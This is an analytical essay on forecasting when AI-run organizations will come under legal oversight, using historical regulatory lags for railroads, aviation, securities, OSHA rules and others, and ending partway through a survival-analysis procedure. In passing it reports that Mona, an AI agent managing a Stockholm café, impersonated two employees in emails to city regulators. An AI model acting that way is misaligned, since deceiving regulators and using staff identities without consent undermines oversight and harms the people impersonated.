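# Forecasting the oversight of AI-run organizations from historical regulatory lags

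## What is being forecast and how reference class forecasting works

Regulatory lag is the time between the arrival of a new capability and the first law that aims to check it. American railroads ran for more than fifty years before Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, and people also traded securities and derivatives for long periods before national law dealt with either. Companies have now begun to let AI systems run small businesses. If the past cases are similar enough, their lags might support a forecast of when AI-run organizations will come under effective oversight. This technique, called reference class forecasting, predicts a new case from the spread of outcomes among comparable past cases (the reference class).

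Here, an AI-run organization is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most operating and strategic decisions, even if humans formally hold office. Operating decisions include what to order and whom to put on the Saturday shift. Strategic decisions include what business to be in, how much to invest and when to close. The definition excludes firms whose software does all the work while people choose the aims. *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (2026), by Amjad Masad, head of the software firm Replit, promotes a company of this kind, in which people set the direction and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) execute the work. The definition could include a firm with thousands of human employees, so it is wider than the consultancy BCG's "AI-only firm", which has an AI chief executive and no human staff. BCG described such a firm in 2025 as still conceptual.

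### How near one was in late 2026

The closest documented examples belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to see what happens. It began in about mid-2025 with a vending machine in the office of the AI company Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that a year later the startup also had a shop and a café, and that its co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agents ran both without a single human decision-maker. The details of the two businesses make his claim hard to accept without qualification.

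The lab signed a three-year lease for the shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours and hired the staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website from its thirteenth day, Luna reported making dozens of decisions daily. It said no human had approved that week's orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, or the changes to the staff schedule. It referred broken tools and strategic uncertainties to the humans at the lab, whom it calls the Board. Luna wrote this account of itself to answer sceptics on a web forum, so it is weak evidence of how often people stepped in.

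A dismissal in August gives better evidence. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. The employee received warnings and extra training but faced no contractual action until Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay.

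An AI agent named Mona manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. According to an Associated Press report that PBS carried in May 2026, Mona controlled almost everything, including hiring and inventory, except brewing and serving the coffee. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes one human from Andon Labs who looks after the register and the technical side and rarely comes by. When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, the café had lost 93.8 percent of its starting 300,000 kronor. It was still open in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. The café presumably survives because Andon Labs keeps paying for it, which is a strategic decision that humans make.

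Skyfall AI, another startup with a more commercial purpose, was looking in July 2026 for a small software or online retail business to buy for up to $1 million. According to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, its AI was to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrank. By November its system, Steve-001, was running three businesses the company had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7 percent, while another was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. Three businesses over a few months provide too little evidence to separate good management from luck. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, describes a hybrid, HurumoAI, where agents head sales,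 technology and personnel and the journalist Evan Ratliff shares the post of chief executive with another agent.

Whether any of these counts as AI-run depends on whether one weighs decisions by number or by consequence. Luna makes nearly all of them, but humans still make many of the consequential ones: whether the business exists, how much money it gets, which AI model runs it, and whether a person loses a job. A fair reading is that a few very small businesses, each inside a company that humans run, had reached the edge of the definition by late 2026, while most firms were far from it. Fortune (2026) cites a KPMG report from the first quarter of the year in which 14 percent of businesses said they were deploying AI agents and 9 percent said they were coordinating several across their workflows. Petersson guesses, as Lichtenberg records, that AI could replace the people who run something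 like Walmart in about two years and those in health care in about five. Petersson sells this idea for a living, which is a reason to give his guess less weight.

### Regulatory lag, regulatory delay and drift

Regulatory lag here means the time from a stated start event, such as first commercial use, to a stated end event, such as the first national statute aimed at the capability. The length depends on which events are chosen. For American aviation, the lag to the Air Commerce Act of 1926 is 23 years if measured from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, but 12 years if measured from the first scheduled passenger service in 1914. The definition specifies a statute aimed at the capability because general law applies from the first day. For example, the Stockholm café passed an examination by Swedish labour inspectors, who were enforcing general workplace rules. A law about who or what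 may manage a workplace would be a separate step. A first statute can also be weak, so the end of the lag marks the earliest point at which effective oversight could begin.

Regulatory delay is the time the public goes without a usable technology while it waits for permission, as a new drug waits for approval. During a regulatory lag, by contrast, the product is available without a check. Most software has been subject to lag because nobody needs a licence to release it, and Andon Labs needed no special approval to give an agent a corporate card. Some industries will also impose delay. Lichtenberg attributes the longer wait in health care partly to regulatory complexity, so Petersson's five years is partly a forecast of delay.

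The length of the lag matters most if an AI-run organization drifts, meaning that its conduct moves away from what its owners or the public want. Small cases have already occurred. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators within two weeks of taking over the café. Drift can also be sudden. The café's barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Nextgov/FCW that the manager was easygoing at first but later began to check stock down to the box and ask why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. He attributes the change to Andon Labs replacing Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An approval given in April would have been based on how the manager behaved before that change.

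Suppose that drift does a fixed amount of harm *c* to the public each year. Over a lag of *L* years the total harm is *cL*, so doubling the lag doubles the harm. If the organization instead drifts further every year, so that the annual harm rises steadily as *gt* (where *t* is the number of years since the drift began), the total is ½*gL*², and doubling the lag quadruples the harm. Customers and suppliers also come to depend on an organization over time, which makes late correction more harmful than these formulas suggest.

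A year without a statute is not always dangerous, because financial checks limit drift that hurts the owner. Owners watch their own money, and a café with ten customers a day would normally close. These checks do little about drift that profits the owner at someone else's expense, so the public depends on law to limit it.

### The inside view and the outside view

One way to forecast how long the lag will be is to study the case itself, including the bills before legislatures, the lobbying, the latest incident, and public opinion. Psychologists call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

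Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a mistake of his own, retold in *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024). Kahneman and several colleagues planned to write a textbook and agreed that it would take about two years, with estimates ranging from one and a half to two and a half. Kahneman then asked the only colleague with much experience of such books how long they usually took. The colleague could not recall one that had taken less than seven years, and added that about 40 percent were never finished. The group was briefly alarmed, but the forecast "seemed unreal", so after a few minutes' debate they carried on as before with the book, which took eight years.

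Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, tells the same story in more detail and says the project was a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Everyone, including the expert, wrote down an estimate, and all the estimates fell between 18 and 30 months. So the expert remembered the relevant history but didn't use it until somebody asked. None of the completed projects had taken more than ten years. When asked whether this team was better than the earlier ones, the expert judged it slightly below average.

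The 40 percent of projects that were never finished deserve more attention than they usually get, because leaving them out makes the forecast too short. The projects that were finished typically took seven to ten years. But because only 60 percent of all projects were finished, half of the whole group was done only when five-sixths of the eventual finishers were, which must have been late in that range. A forecast of regulatory lag will also be too short if it counts only the capabilities that some legislature eventually regulated.

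This anecdote is weak evidence, since it is a single case that people retell because the outside view turned out to be more accurate. Flyvbjerg cites some more systematic evidence from a study in which new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first had to answer questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20 percent lower.

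People resist the outside view because their own case feels special. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this uniqueness bias. They asked the managers of 219 information technology projects to rate, from one to ten, how unique and hard to compare with others each project was. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. However, the managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so those who had gone over budget had a reason to call their projects unique. The researchers found no association with schedule overruns, which are more relevant here because regulatory lags are also measured in time. The study therefore supports a general suspicion of claims that "this time is different" more than it supports any claim about dates.

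### The steps of the method

Building on Kahneman and Tversky's work, Flyvbjerg sets out reference class forecasting in three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past cases. It must be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable with the case in hand.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on a sufficient number of cases.
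3. Compare the case in hand with the distribution, to find its most likely outcome.

For AI-run organizations, the class would consist of earlier corporate capabilities, such as railroads and derivatives, and the outcome would be the regulatory lag of each. The third step leaves some room for the inside view. The forecaster moves a first guess toward the class average and widens the range of uncertainty toward the range seen in the class. If *m* is the class average and *g* the first guess, the forecast is *m* + *r*(*g* − *m*), where *r* runs from 0, for a guess that carries no information, to 1, for a guess that deserves complete trust. If the average for finished textbooks is 8.5 years and the team's guess is 2 years, an *r* of 0.2 gives a forecast of 7.2 years. The expert could name no advantage this team had over the others, which suggests an *r* close to 0.

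Reference class forecasting is useful for this question because it restrains both alarm and complacency. Forecasters start from a figure based on the distribution of past lags rather than from the details of one case, and anyone who expects AI-run organizations to fall far from that figure has to explain why. Without that starting point, someone who reads about the emails to the Stockholm regulators may conclude that law will never catch up with such organizations, while someone who reads that the same café passed its labour inspection may conclude that it already has.

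The method is less clearly suited to a case this new. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. By this reasoning, the method helps most with projects that are new to their planners but have been done elsewhere. California had never built a high-speed railway, for example, but other places had built dozens. Nobody has regulated a large AI-run organization for long enough to provide lessons. The best reply is that the forecast is about how legislatures behave, and they have dealt with unfamiliar capabilities many times. The strength of this reply depends on whether they respond to AI-run organizations roughly as they responded to those earlier capabilities.

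There are four reasons to doubt such a forecast. First, with only a dozen lags, changing one or two dates can shift the result. Second, capabilities that were never regulated leave no statute for historians to find, so they are missing from the sample and the average lag comes out too short. Third, the cases differ, and it is not obvious that a railroad and a derivatives contract belong in one distribution. Fourth, AI agents act in seconds and their owners can replace the underlying model in a day, so a lag of the same number of years may allow far more unsupervised activity than it did for railroads. High-frequency trading has already raised this worry in finance.

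## Choosing the cases and dating each lag

Choosing the start and end events for a regulatory lag is harder than finding the years in which they happened, which are usually easy to look up. With only a dozen cases, the choice of events can change the answer by more than any later statistical refinement.

### Possible start events

The earliest candidate for the start of a lag is feasibility, the point at which someone could have built the technology. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whose notes from June 2013 are a rare attempt to collect such lags, defined regulatory lag as the gap between feasibility and the regulation that reacts to a technology. Feasibility is hard to date and can give odd results. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, because airplanes needed engines that were powerful for their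 weight, which arrived around 1880. Counting from the late 1880s, the lag before the United States had a federal aviation law was almost forty years, including about fifteen before anyone had flown an airplane.

Invention is also a poor starting date, because an invention that nobody sells gives a legislature little to regulate. Gross et al. (2018) found that a range of energy technologies took from 20 to almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread deployment. If some lags are measured from invention and others from mass use, they could therefore differ by several decades for reasons unrelated to how legislatures behave.

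First commercial use is a better start date for the lag for most purposes. The first sale or paid fare usually leaves a record, and from that day a company can harm people who had no part in developing the technology. But the first commercial user may be tiny. Mass use is closer to the point at which a legislator might notice, but dating it requires a threshold, and careful researchers will choose different ones.

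A researcher could also start from the first visible harm, on the grounds that law responds to harm more than to technology. The European Environment Agency dates the earliest account of the danger of asbestos work to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed it among four dusty occupations that were demonstrably injuring workers. The lag from her warning is 33 years if it ends with Britain's first asbestos regulations in 1931, or 101 if it ends with the completed ban in 1999. The time before harm becomes visible also varies. A lung disease may take decades to appear, while a train on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway killed a member of Parliament, William Huskisson, on the line's opening day.

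The shortest lags are measured from a crisis. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took about five weeks to publish new rules for halting trade in individual shares. Such a lag is of little use for forecasting, because the forecaster would first have to predict the crisis. For AI-run organizations, the start event should have already happened or be recognizable when it happens, which favours first commercial use.

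### Possible end events

The first statute is the easiest end event to date because it became law on a specific day. But a legislature may pass a statute years before it creates an agency to apply it, the agency may lack the powers it needs, and companies may have years to comply. For example, an 1893 law required American railroads to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, but Congress gave them seven years to do so.

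The end event also has to be a law that restricts the capability. In 2000 Congress passed a statute on swaps, which are private contracts to exchange streams of payments, but its main effect was to exempt most of them from regulation. Counting that statute as the end event would wrongly shorten the lag for swaps by ten years.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI that controls robots and other machines, divides the lag into three parts. The observational lag is the time before the authorities can see what is happening, which the article would measure by delays in reporting. The institutional lag is the time institutions take to respond. The distributive lag is the time it takes to adjust who gains and who loses. This division is useful because faster reporting would shorten only the first part. But historians rarely know when officials first understood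 a problem, so for old cases the observational and institutional lags have to be measured as a single period ending with the statute.

### Railroads and aviation measured several ways

The lag for railroads depends heavily on which events are chosen. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad opened to the public in 1830. By the 1870s, farmers in the Granger movement controlled several state legislatures in the West and South, which passed laws against the railroads' pricing. The lag was 40 years or a little more if it ends with those state laws, and 57 years if it ends with the federal Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887.

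That act was weak. It required rates to be reasonable but gave the new Interstate Commerce Commission no power to set them. Some of its provisions encouraged competition while others penalized it, and regulators found it hard to determine which rates were discriminatory, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. By the end of the 1890s, the commission only monitored railroad statistics and required companies to give notice of their fees, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Congress banned rebates in 1903 and then passed the Hepburn Act, which let the commission set maximum rates. The Hepburn Act took effect on June 29, 1906, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, so the lag by this measure was 76 years. The lag for the safety equipment, which companies had to have in place by 1900, was 70 years.

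Britain regulated its railways much faster. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830, and in August 1840 Parliament passed an act that required companies to notify the Board of Trade before opening a line and allowed the Board to appoint inspectors. Railways therefore had a lag of 10 years in one country and 57 in the other, even though the starting year was the same.

Part of the difference comes from American federalism. For decades Americans left railroad regulation mainly to the states, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the states' controls. In 1886 it struck down an Illinois law and held that only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Congress acted within months. The 57-year lag therefore includes the period when the country relied on the states as well as the time Congress took to respond once that arrangement failed. American states may also be the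 first to pass laws on AI-run organizations, and a forecast that counts only federal statutes would miss them.

In aviation, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 came 23 years after the Wright brothers' flight but only 12 years after the first passenger service, a flying boat across Tampa Bay that opened in 1914 and closed after about four months. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926, so if the starting point is mass use, the law came first and there was no lag. Choosing a later end event lengthens the lag. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the Federal Aviation Administration and centralized safety oversight. Using that act would make the lag 44 years from the first service.

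People who compare countries usually date British regulation of flying to 1920, 17 years after the Wrights' first flight. By the commercial rule, the lag was about a year, because regular flights between London and Paris began in August 1919. Parliament had also passed an act to protect the public from aircraft in 1911, when Britain had no airline. Someone could therefore use correct dates to argue that legislatures are quick, by citing the 1911 act, or that they are slow, by citing the 23-year lag in America.

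### How earlier compilations chose their cases

Branwen went looking for data on how long law takes to catch up with a new technology and found very little, since most of the research dealt with industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance and utilities. The notes therefore estimate a few lags directly. The three main examples are these:

- Computer hacking, which Branwen traces to people who manipulated telephone networks in the mid-1960s. Federal computer crime law came in the mid-1980s, about two decades later, and serious enforcement only around 1990.
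- High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. It became possible in 1998 and grew quickly from 2005. When Branwen wrote, Congress had passed no law on it, so the lag stood at 15 years and was still running.
- Driverless cars, which Branwen dates from 2005, when several vehicles completed a desert race that the American military research agency DARPA had organized. Nevada passed the first law in 2011, after 6 years.

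These notes are careful, and they include a case with no ending, which many lists would drop. But the three lags measure different things. The one for driverless cars starts with a competition, years before anyone sold a ride. It ends with a state law that Google had asked for, because companies wanted to know that they could test and eventually license the cars. That makes it closer to a regulatory delay, in which companies wait for permission, than to a regulatory lag. The examples also seem to be ones that interested Branwen, who gives no selection rule, so an average of the three would reflect those interests as well as the behaviour of legislatures.

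*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer reports choosing these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to use them as models for governing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer also wanted cases that differed from one another, so that they would offer a wider variety of lessons.

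Those are sensible reasons for a study of how to govern AI. They suit a study of timing less well, because people tend to cite famous cases, and a case may be famous because governments responded to it in an unusual way. None of the four fits the pattern of a company using a new capability until a legislature steps in:

- Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning, which is why Branwen left them out. The atomic energy agency dates from 1957 and the non-proliferation treaty from 1968, respectively 12 and 23 years after the first use of the bomb, but both dealt mainly with states.
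- The American government paid for the early internet and then deliberately handed it over, privatizing the main network's infrastructure in 1995.
- With encryption the order was reversed. The state had a near monopoly before the 1970s, restricted exports as commercial demand grew, and dismantled most of the restrictions a few years after a critical National Academies report in 1996.
- In genetic engineering, scientists halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s and agreed on restrictions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The guidelines that followed were not a statute.

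*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, compares several recent books that draw on other histories. Verity Harding uses the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet, and Waqar Zaidi uses aviation and atomic energy. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson cover a thousand years, though mostly the period since the industrial revolution. These choices are defensible for a book, but there is no reason to expect the average lag calculated from one book's examples to match the average from another's.

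*Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) is the most systematic collection, though its subject is narrower. It uses hand-collected data on the years in which countries adopted six measures: bans on leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, plastic bags and smoking in public places, and the duty to wear a seatbelt. Because the list is the same for every country, nobody can make a country look fast by choosing its best example. Countries that adopted one measure early were not especially early with the others, and a country's level of economic development was often a poor predictor of how early it acted. The study covers products that some governments had already decided to restrict, so it can't show how often governments never act.

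### A sounder procedure

A researcher should write the inclusion rule before looking up any lags. Someone who knows that cars went 58 years without federal safety standards can find a reason to leave them out, such as that the states registered vehicles and licensed drivers. The reason may be a good one, but it has to apply to railroads too, since the states also regulated them first.

A selection rule for this subject might include every capability that meets three conditions: private organizations in the United States or the European Union used it commercially after 1800, no national or EU law restricted it when they began, and at least one legislature held a hearing about the harm it did. The last condition excludes trivial novelties but keeps capabilities that legislatures discussed and never regulated.

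Such a rule would bring in fairly well-known cases that a list made from memory tends to miss. The National Archives calls railroads the first industry subject to federal regulation, but Congress had already passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, a lag of 31 years from when Robert Fulton began the first regular passenger service on the Hudson River. The first commercial telephone exchange opened in 1878, and telephone companies came under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1910, a lag of 32 years.

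Two people should then date the cases separately. Ideally, the person who dates the starts does not know the end dates, because someone who remembers that Congress acted in 1933 may choose a start that fits a tidy story. The coding rule must be precise enough that both people apply it the same way. The QoG Institute's *Change lead content in petrol policy*, an entry in a Swedish research institute's database, is an example of such a rule. A country gets a 1 for each year in which its policy on lead emissions from vehicles changed, including the year it first introduced one, and a 0 for every other year. Two people could apply this and mostly agree. To calculate lags from it, however, a researcher would have to take only the first 1 for each country and check that it marked a restriction, because the rule does not distinguish tightening a policy from loosening it.

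When the two coders disagree, they should publish both dates with their reasons. A compromise year would hide that the case is doubtful. If one coder starts aviation in 1903 and the other in 1914, a compromise of 1908 or 1909 would also match no relevant event.

This is slow work for a person with a library, but Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, has shown how to do something similar on a larger scale. In 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess whether people could have come up with each of 166 inventions earlier. He started from a short list by the writer Jason Crawford of ideas that seemed to have arrived late, such as the wheel and the bicycle. In most cases the answer was no. Marginal Revolution concludes that most useful technologies appear quite soon after they become possible, which nobody could have learned from a few famous late arrivals.

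A study of regulatory lags could copy this by asking an AI model the same questions about every capability on a long list: who first sold it, when the first recorded harm occurred, which statute first restricted it, and what the source is for each date. People would still need to check the answers. Comparing two runs of the same model can't replace comparing two independent coders, because both runs may repeat the same common mistake.

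A longer list would make each date matter less. Moving the start of aviation from 1914 to 1903 adds 11 years to one lag, which raises the average of 12 cases by almost a year and the average of 166 cases by less than a month. But adding cases doesn't correct a bad rule for dating starts. If the rule puts every start ten years too early, the average lag is ten years too long however many cases there are.

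### Twelve cases

The table applies one rule to twelve well-known cases. Each lag starts with the first commercial use in the United States or Europe, or with the beginning of widespread use if the first use was small or long ago. It ends with the first US federal or EU statute intended to restrict the capability. The last column marks dates for which a careful researcher could choose another year.

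| Capability | Start | First statute | Lag (years) | Doubtful date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1830, Baltimore and Ohio | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act | 57 | – |
| Trusts | 1882, Standard Oil Trust | 1890, Sherman Act | 8 | Start |
| Mass-sold securities | 1919, postwar sales to the public | 1933, Securities Act | 14 | Start |
| Radio broadcasting | 1920, station KDKA | 1927, Radio Act | 7 | End |
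| Airlines | 1914, Tampa Bay service | 1926, Air Commerce Act | 12 | – |
| Cars | 1908, Ford Model T | 1966, Motor Vehicle Safety Act | 58 | Both |
| Swaps | 1981, IBM and World Bank | 2010, Dodd–Frank Act | 29 | – |
| Computer intrusion | 1965, telephone hacking | 1984, Comprehensive Crime Control Act | 19 | Start |
| High-frequency trading | 1998, first feasible | 2014, MiFID II (EU) | 16 | Start |
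| Internet platforms | 1996, early commercial web | 2022, Digital Services Act (EU) | 26 | Both |
| Crypto exchanges | 2010, Mt. Gox | 2023, MiCA (EU) | 13 | End |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 2024, AI Act (EU) | 2 | Start |

The median lag is 15 years, halfway between the 14 years for securities and the 16 for high-frequency trading. The lags range from 2 to 58 years.

Only three rows have no serious doubt about either date. The start for securities is probably the weakest date in the table. It marks the years after the First World War, when brokers began selling shares to large numbers of ordinary households, but the problem was clearly older, since Kansas had passed a law against fraudulent share selling in 1911. If trading among brokers counts, the start goes back at least to 1792, when a group of them signed an agreement in New York, and the lag becomes 141 years. The starts for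 trusts, cars and generative AI could also be earlier, because Standard Oil had a smaller trust agreement in 1879, companies were selling cars in America by 1896, and OpenAI had been selling access to its GPT-3 model since 2020.

The start date for computer intrusion is doubtful because the people Branwen describes were breaking into telephone networks. The end date is firmer. Congress created the relevant section of the criminal code in 1984, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Branwen and other writers often cite, amended that section.

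The doubtful end dates mostly depend on what counts as a statute aimed at a capability. Congress required radio stations to have licences in 1912, but the table omits that law because radio was then used for messages between ships and the shore, and nobody was yet broadcasting to the public. Congress also passed a law on car emissions in 1965, a year before the safety law. An EU directive of 2018 brought crypto exchanges under the rules against money laundering, and an EU regulation of 2019 dealt with how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. A strict reader could count each of these EU laws as the first statute for its case, which would make the lag 8 years for crypto exchanges and 23 for platforms.

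The 2-year lag for generative AI measures how long legislators took to extend and finish a bill that already existed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added provisions for general-purpose models before passing it. A legislature starting without a bill would probably have needed longer.

The first eight cases end with an act of Congress and the last four with an EU law, because the EU acted first. Counting whichever of the two legislatures was quicker makes the recent lags shorter than counting Congress alone. If the British Parliament were counted in the same way for the nineteenth century, the railroad lag would be 10 years. Part of any apparent speed-up in the table therefore comes from how the lags were counted.

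How much do these doubts matter to the median? Leaving out any one of the twelve cases moves it only to 14 or 16. Adding steamboats and telephones raises it to 17.5. Changing the dating rule has larger effects:

- Dating computer intrusion from 1971, when people were selling devices for making free telephone calls, and high-frequency trading from its rapid growth in 2005, while using the earlier EU laws for platforms and crypto exchanges, lowers the median to 12.5 years.
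- Using strict first commercial use throughout, so that securities start in 1792, cars in 1896 and generative AI in 2020, raises it to 17.5 years.
- Ending each lag when a regulator had working powers or the main rules applied raises it to 20.5 years. Railroads then end in 1906, trusts in 1914 with the Federal Trade Commission, securities in 1934 with the SEC, cars in 1968, swaps in 2013, computer intrusion in 1986, high-frequency trading in 2018, platforms and crypto exchanges in 2024, and generative AI in 2025. Radio and airlines stay as they are.
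- Combining strict first commercial use with working powers gives 24.5 years.

The median lag for the same twelve cases ranges from about 12 to about 25 years, depending on which defensible dates are used. The 15-year figure is near the low end mainly because it is based on first statutes, which come earlier than working powers. It is the right figure for forecasting when a legislature will first act, but too short for forecasting when oversight will be effective.

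The forecast has to date the start of the lag by the same rule as the past cases. If the lag starts at first commercial use, it began for AI-run organizations in 2025 or 2026, with a vending machine, a shop and a café, provided that businesses so small and so dependent on their human owners count. If it starts at widespread use, it has not begun yet. Adding a lag measured from first use to a future year of widespread use would make the forecast too late by however long the technology takes to spread.

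## Cases missing from the record

All twelve cases in the table end with a law. This is more likely because of how people compile such tables than because legislatures always act in the end. Someone who studies regulation usually starts from the statutes and works back to the capabilities they restrict, so a capability that no legislature restricted rarely gets into the table. The resulting survivorship bias makes lags look too short, just as leaving out the abandoned books would have shortened the forecast for Kahneman's textbook.

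Leaving out capabilities that are not yet regulated adds to the error by making lags look shorter, since capabilities regulated quickly enter the record sooner. The effect is worst for recent capabilities. One that first appeared ten years ago can be in the record only if its lag was ten years or less.

### A measurement from workplace safety

Researchers usually cannot measure this error because they don't know which cases are missing. US workplace safety rules are an exception. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes them, normally gives public notice when it starts work on a rule, so researchers can count unfinished rules as well as finished ones.

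The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The standards took an average of 93 months from the first public notice to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. These figures show how long an agency that already has its powers takes once it has decided to act, so they are not regulatory lags in the sense used here. The report is useful here mainly because it also names three rules that were still unfinished and so not in the average.

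OSHA has since finished all three. The table gives two possible starts for each, because OSHA had taken up all three hazards before the dates its officials gave GAO. Lags are differences between calendar years.

| Rule | Start given to GAO | Final rule | Years | Earlier start | Years from earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silica dust | 1997 | March 2016 | 19 | 1974 | 42 |
| Beryllium | 2000 | January 2017 | 17 | 1975 | 42 |
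| Walking surfaces | 2003 | November 2016 | 13 | 1990 | 26 |

Counting from the dates given to GAO, the three rules took about 16 years on average, roughly twice as long as the 58 rules. Including them raises the average from 93 months to 98. The increase is small because only three cases are added to 58, and GAO offered those three only as examples of unfinished work. With the earlier start dates, the average is 110 months.

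There is a good case for using the earlier start dates. GAO's rule was to count from the first public notice, and OSHA first asked for comments on a new silica standard in 1974. That year the government's workplace health institute recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2017), the limit OSHA adopted more than forty years later is essentially the same.

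When an agency abandons an attempt at a rule and begins again, a researcher who counts from the second start misses the years spent on the first. OSHA proposed a standard for beryllium, a light metal that can cause lung disease, in October 1975 but never completed it. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017) reports that a union and others petitioned for an emergency standard in 1999 and 2001. OSHA instead told its staff to gather more research and published a request for information in November 2002. Counting from that request gives a lag of about 14 years. The rule on walking surfaces, which covers slips and falls, had a similar history. Kenney (2016), in *OSHA Issues Final Rule On Walking-Working Surfaces and Fall Protection*, dates it from a 1990 proposal that OSHA reopened in 2003 and again in 2010.

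These rules were too important to leave out of an average. OSHA projected that the silica standard would prevent 642 deaths a year and the beryllium standard 90, though industry groups disputed the silica figure.

Leaving out unfinished work can also create a false trend. OSHA standards finished in the 1990s took 118 months on average and those finished in the 2000s took 91, though GAO saw no clear trend. The 91-month average excludes the time spent on the silica, beryllium and walking-surface rules, which had been in progress for about 13, 10 and 7 years at the end of 2010.

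The finished list also has a fault: it includes rules that did not last. Its fastest entry, at 15 months, is a 1989 update of OSHA's exposure limits for hundreds of substances, including silica. A federal court struck down the update in 1992, and the silica limits reverted to those of 1971. Congress cancelled another entry, the ergonomics standard of 2000, four months after OSHA issued it. A list of first statutes could similarly count a quick law as a short lag even though the law did not last.

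Nine of the 58 standards had time frames set by Congress or a court. They took about 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines can't be credited with the whole difference, because Congress may impose them when the evidence is already strong or the public is already angry, and for at least three of the nine it also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures. Still, a statute on AI-run organizations would probably lead to working rules sooner if it gave its agency a deadline.

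A different kind of selection makes regulation look slower than it is. Scholars like to write about rules that took decades, because there is more to explain. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) objects to general claims built on such case studies. It cites a 1992 study by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong of 150 environmental rules, which found hardly any link between how long a rule took and White House review, a popular explanation for delay. The same caution applies to silica, which illustrates well what GAO's average left out but is a poor guide to how long a typical rule takes.

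### Keeping the unfinished cases

The last four cases in the twelve-case table have end dates only because the table uses EU laws for them. Measured by how long Congress takes, none of the four has an end date yet, so they are censored cases, meaning that only a minimum lag is known. At the end of 2026 the minimum was 28 years for high-frequency trading, 30 for internet platforms, 16 for crypto exchanges and 4 for generative AI.

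Dropping the four cases in which Congress has not yet passed a law leaves eight lags with a median of 16.5 years, but wrongly ignores the thirty years that Congress has let platforms operate without one. Treating each of the four minimum lags as final gives a median of 17.5 years, which would be right only if Congress passed all four laws before the end of the year.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method in 1958. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It uses each censored case for as long as that case has been under observation and then removes it from the count. The steps are:

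1. Put all the cases in order of lag, finished and censored together.
2. At each lag where Congress passed a law, count the cases that had waited at least that long without one. Call this number *n*, and call the number regulated at that point *d*.
3. Multiply the share of cases still unregulated by (1 − *d*/*n*).
4. At each lag where a case is censored, leave the share as it is, but reduce the count for the next step by one.
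5. Read off the median, which is the first lag at which the share falls to half or below.

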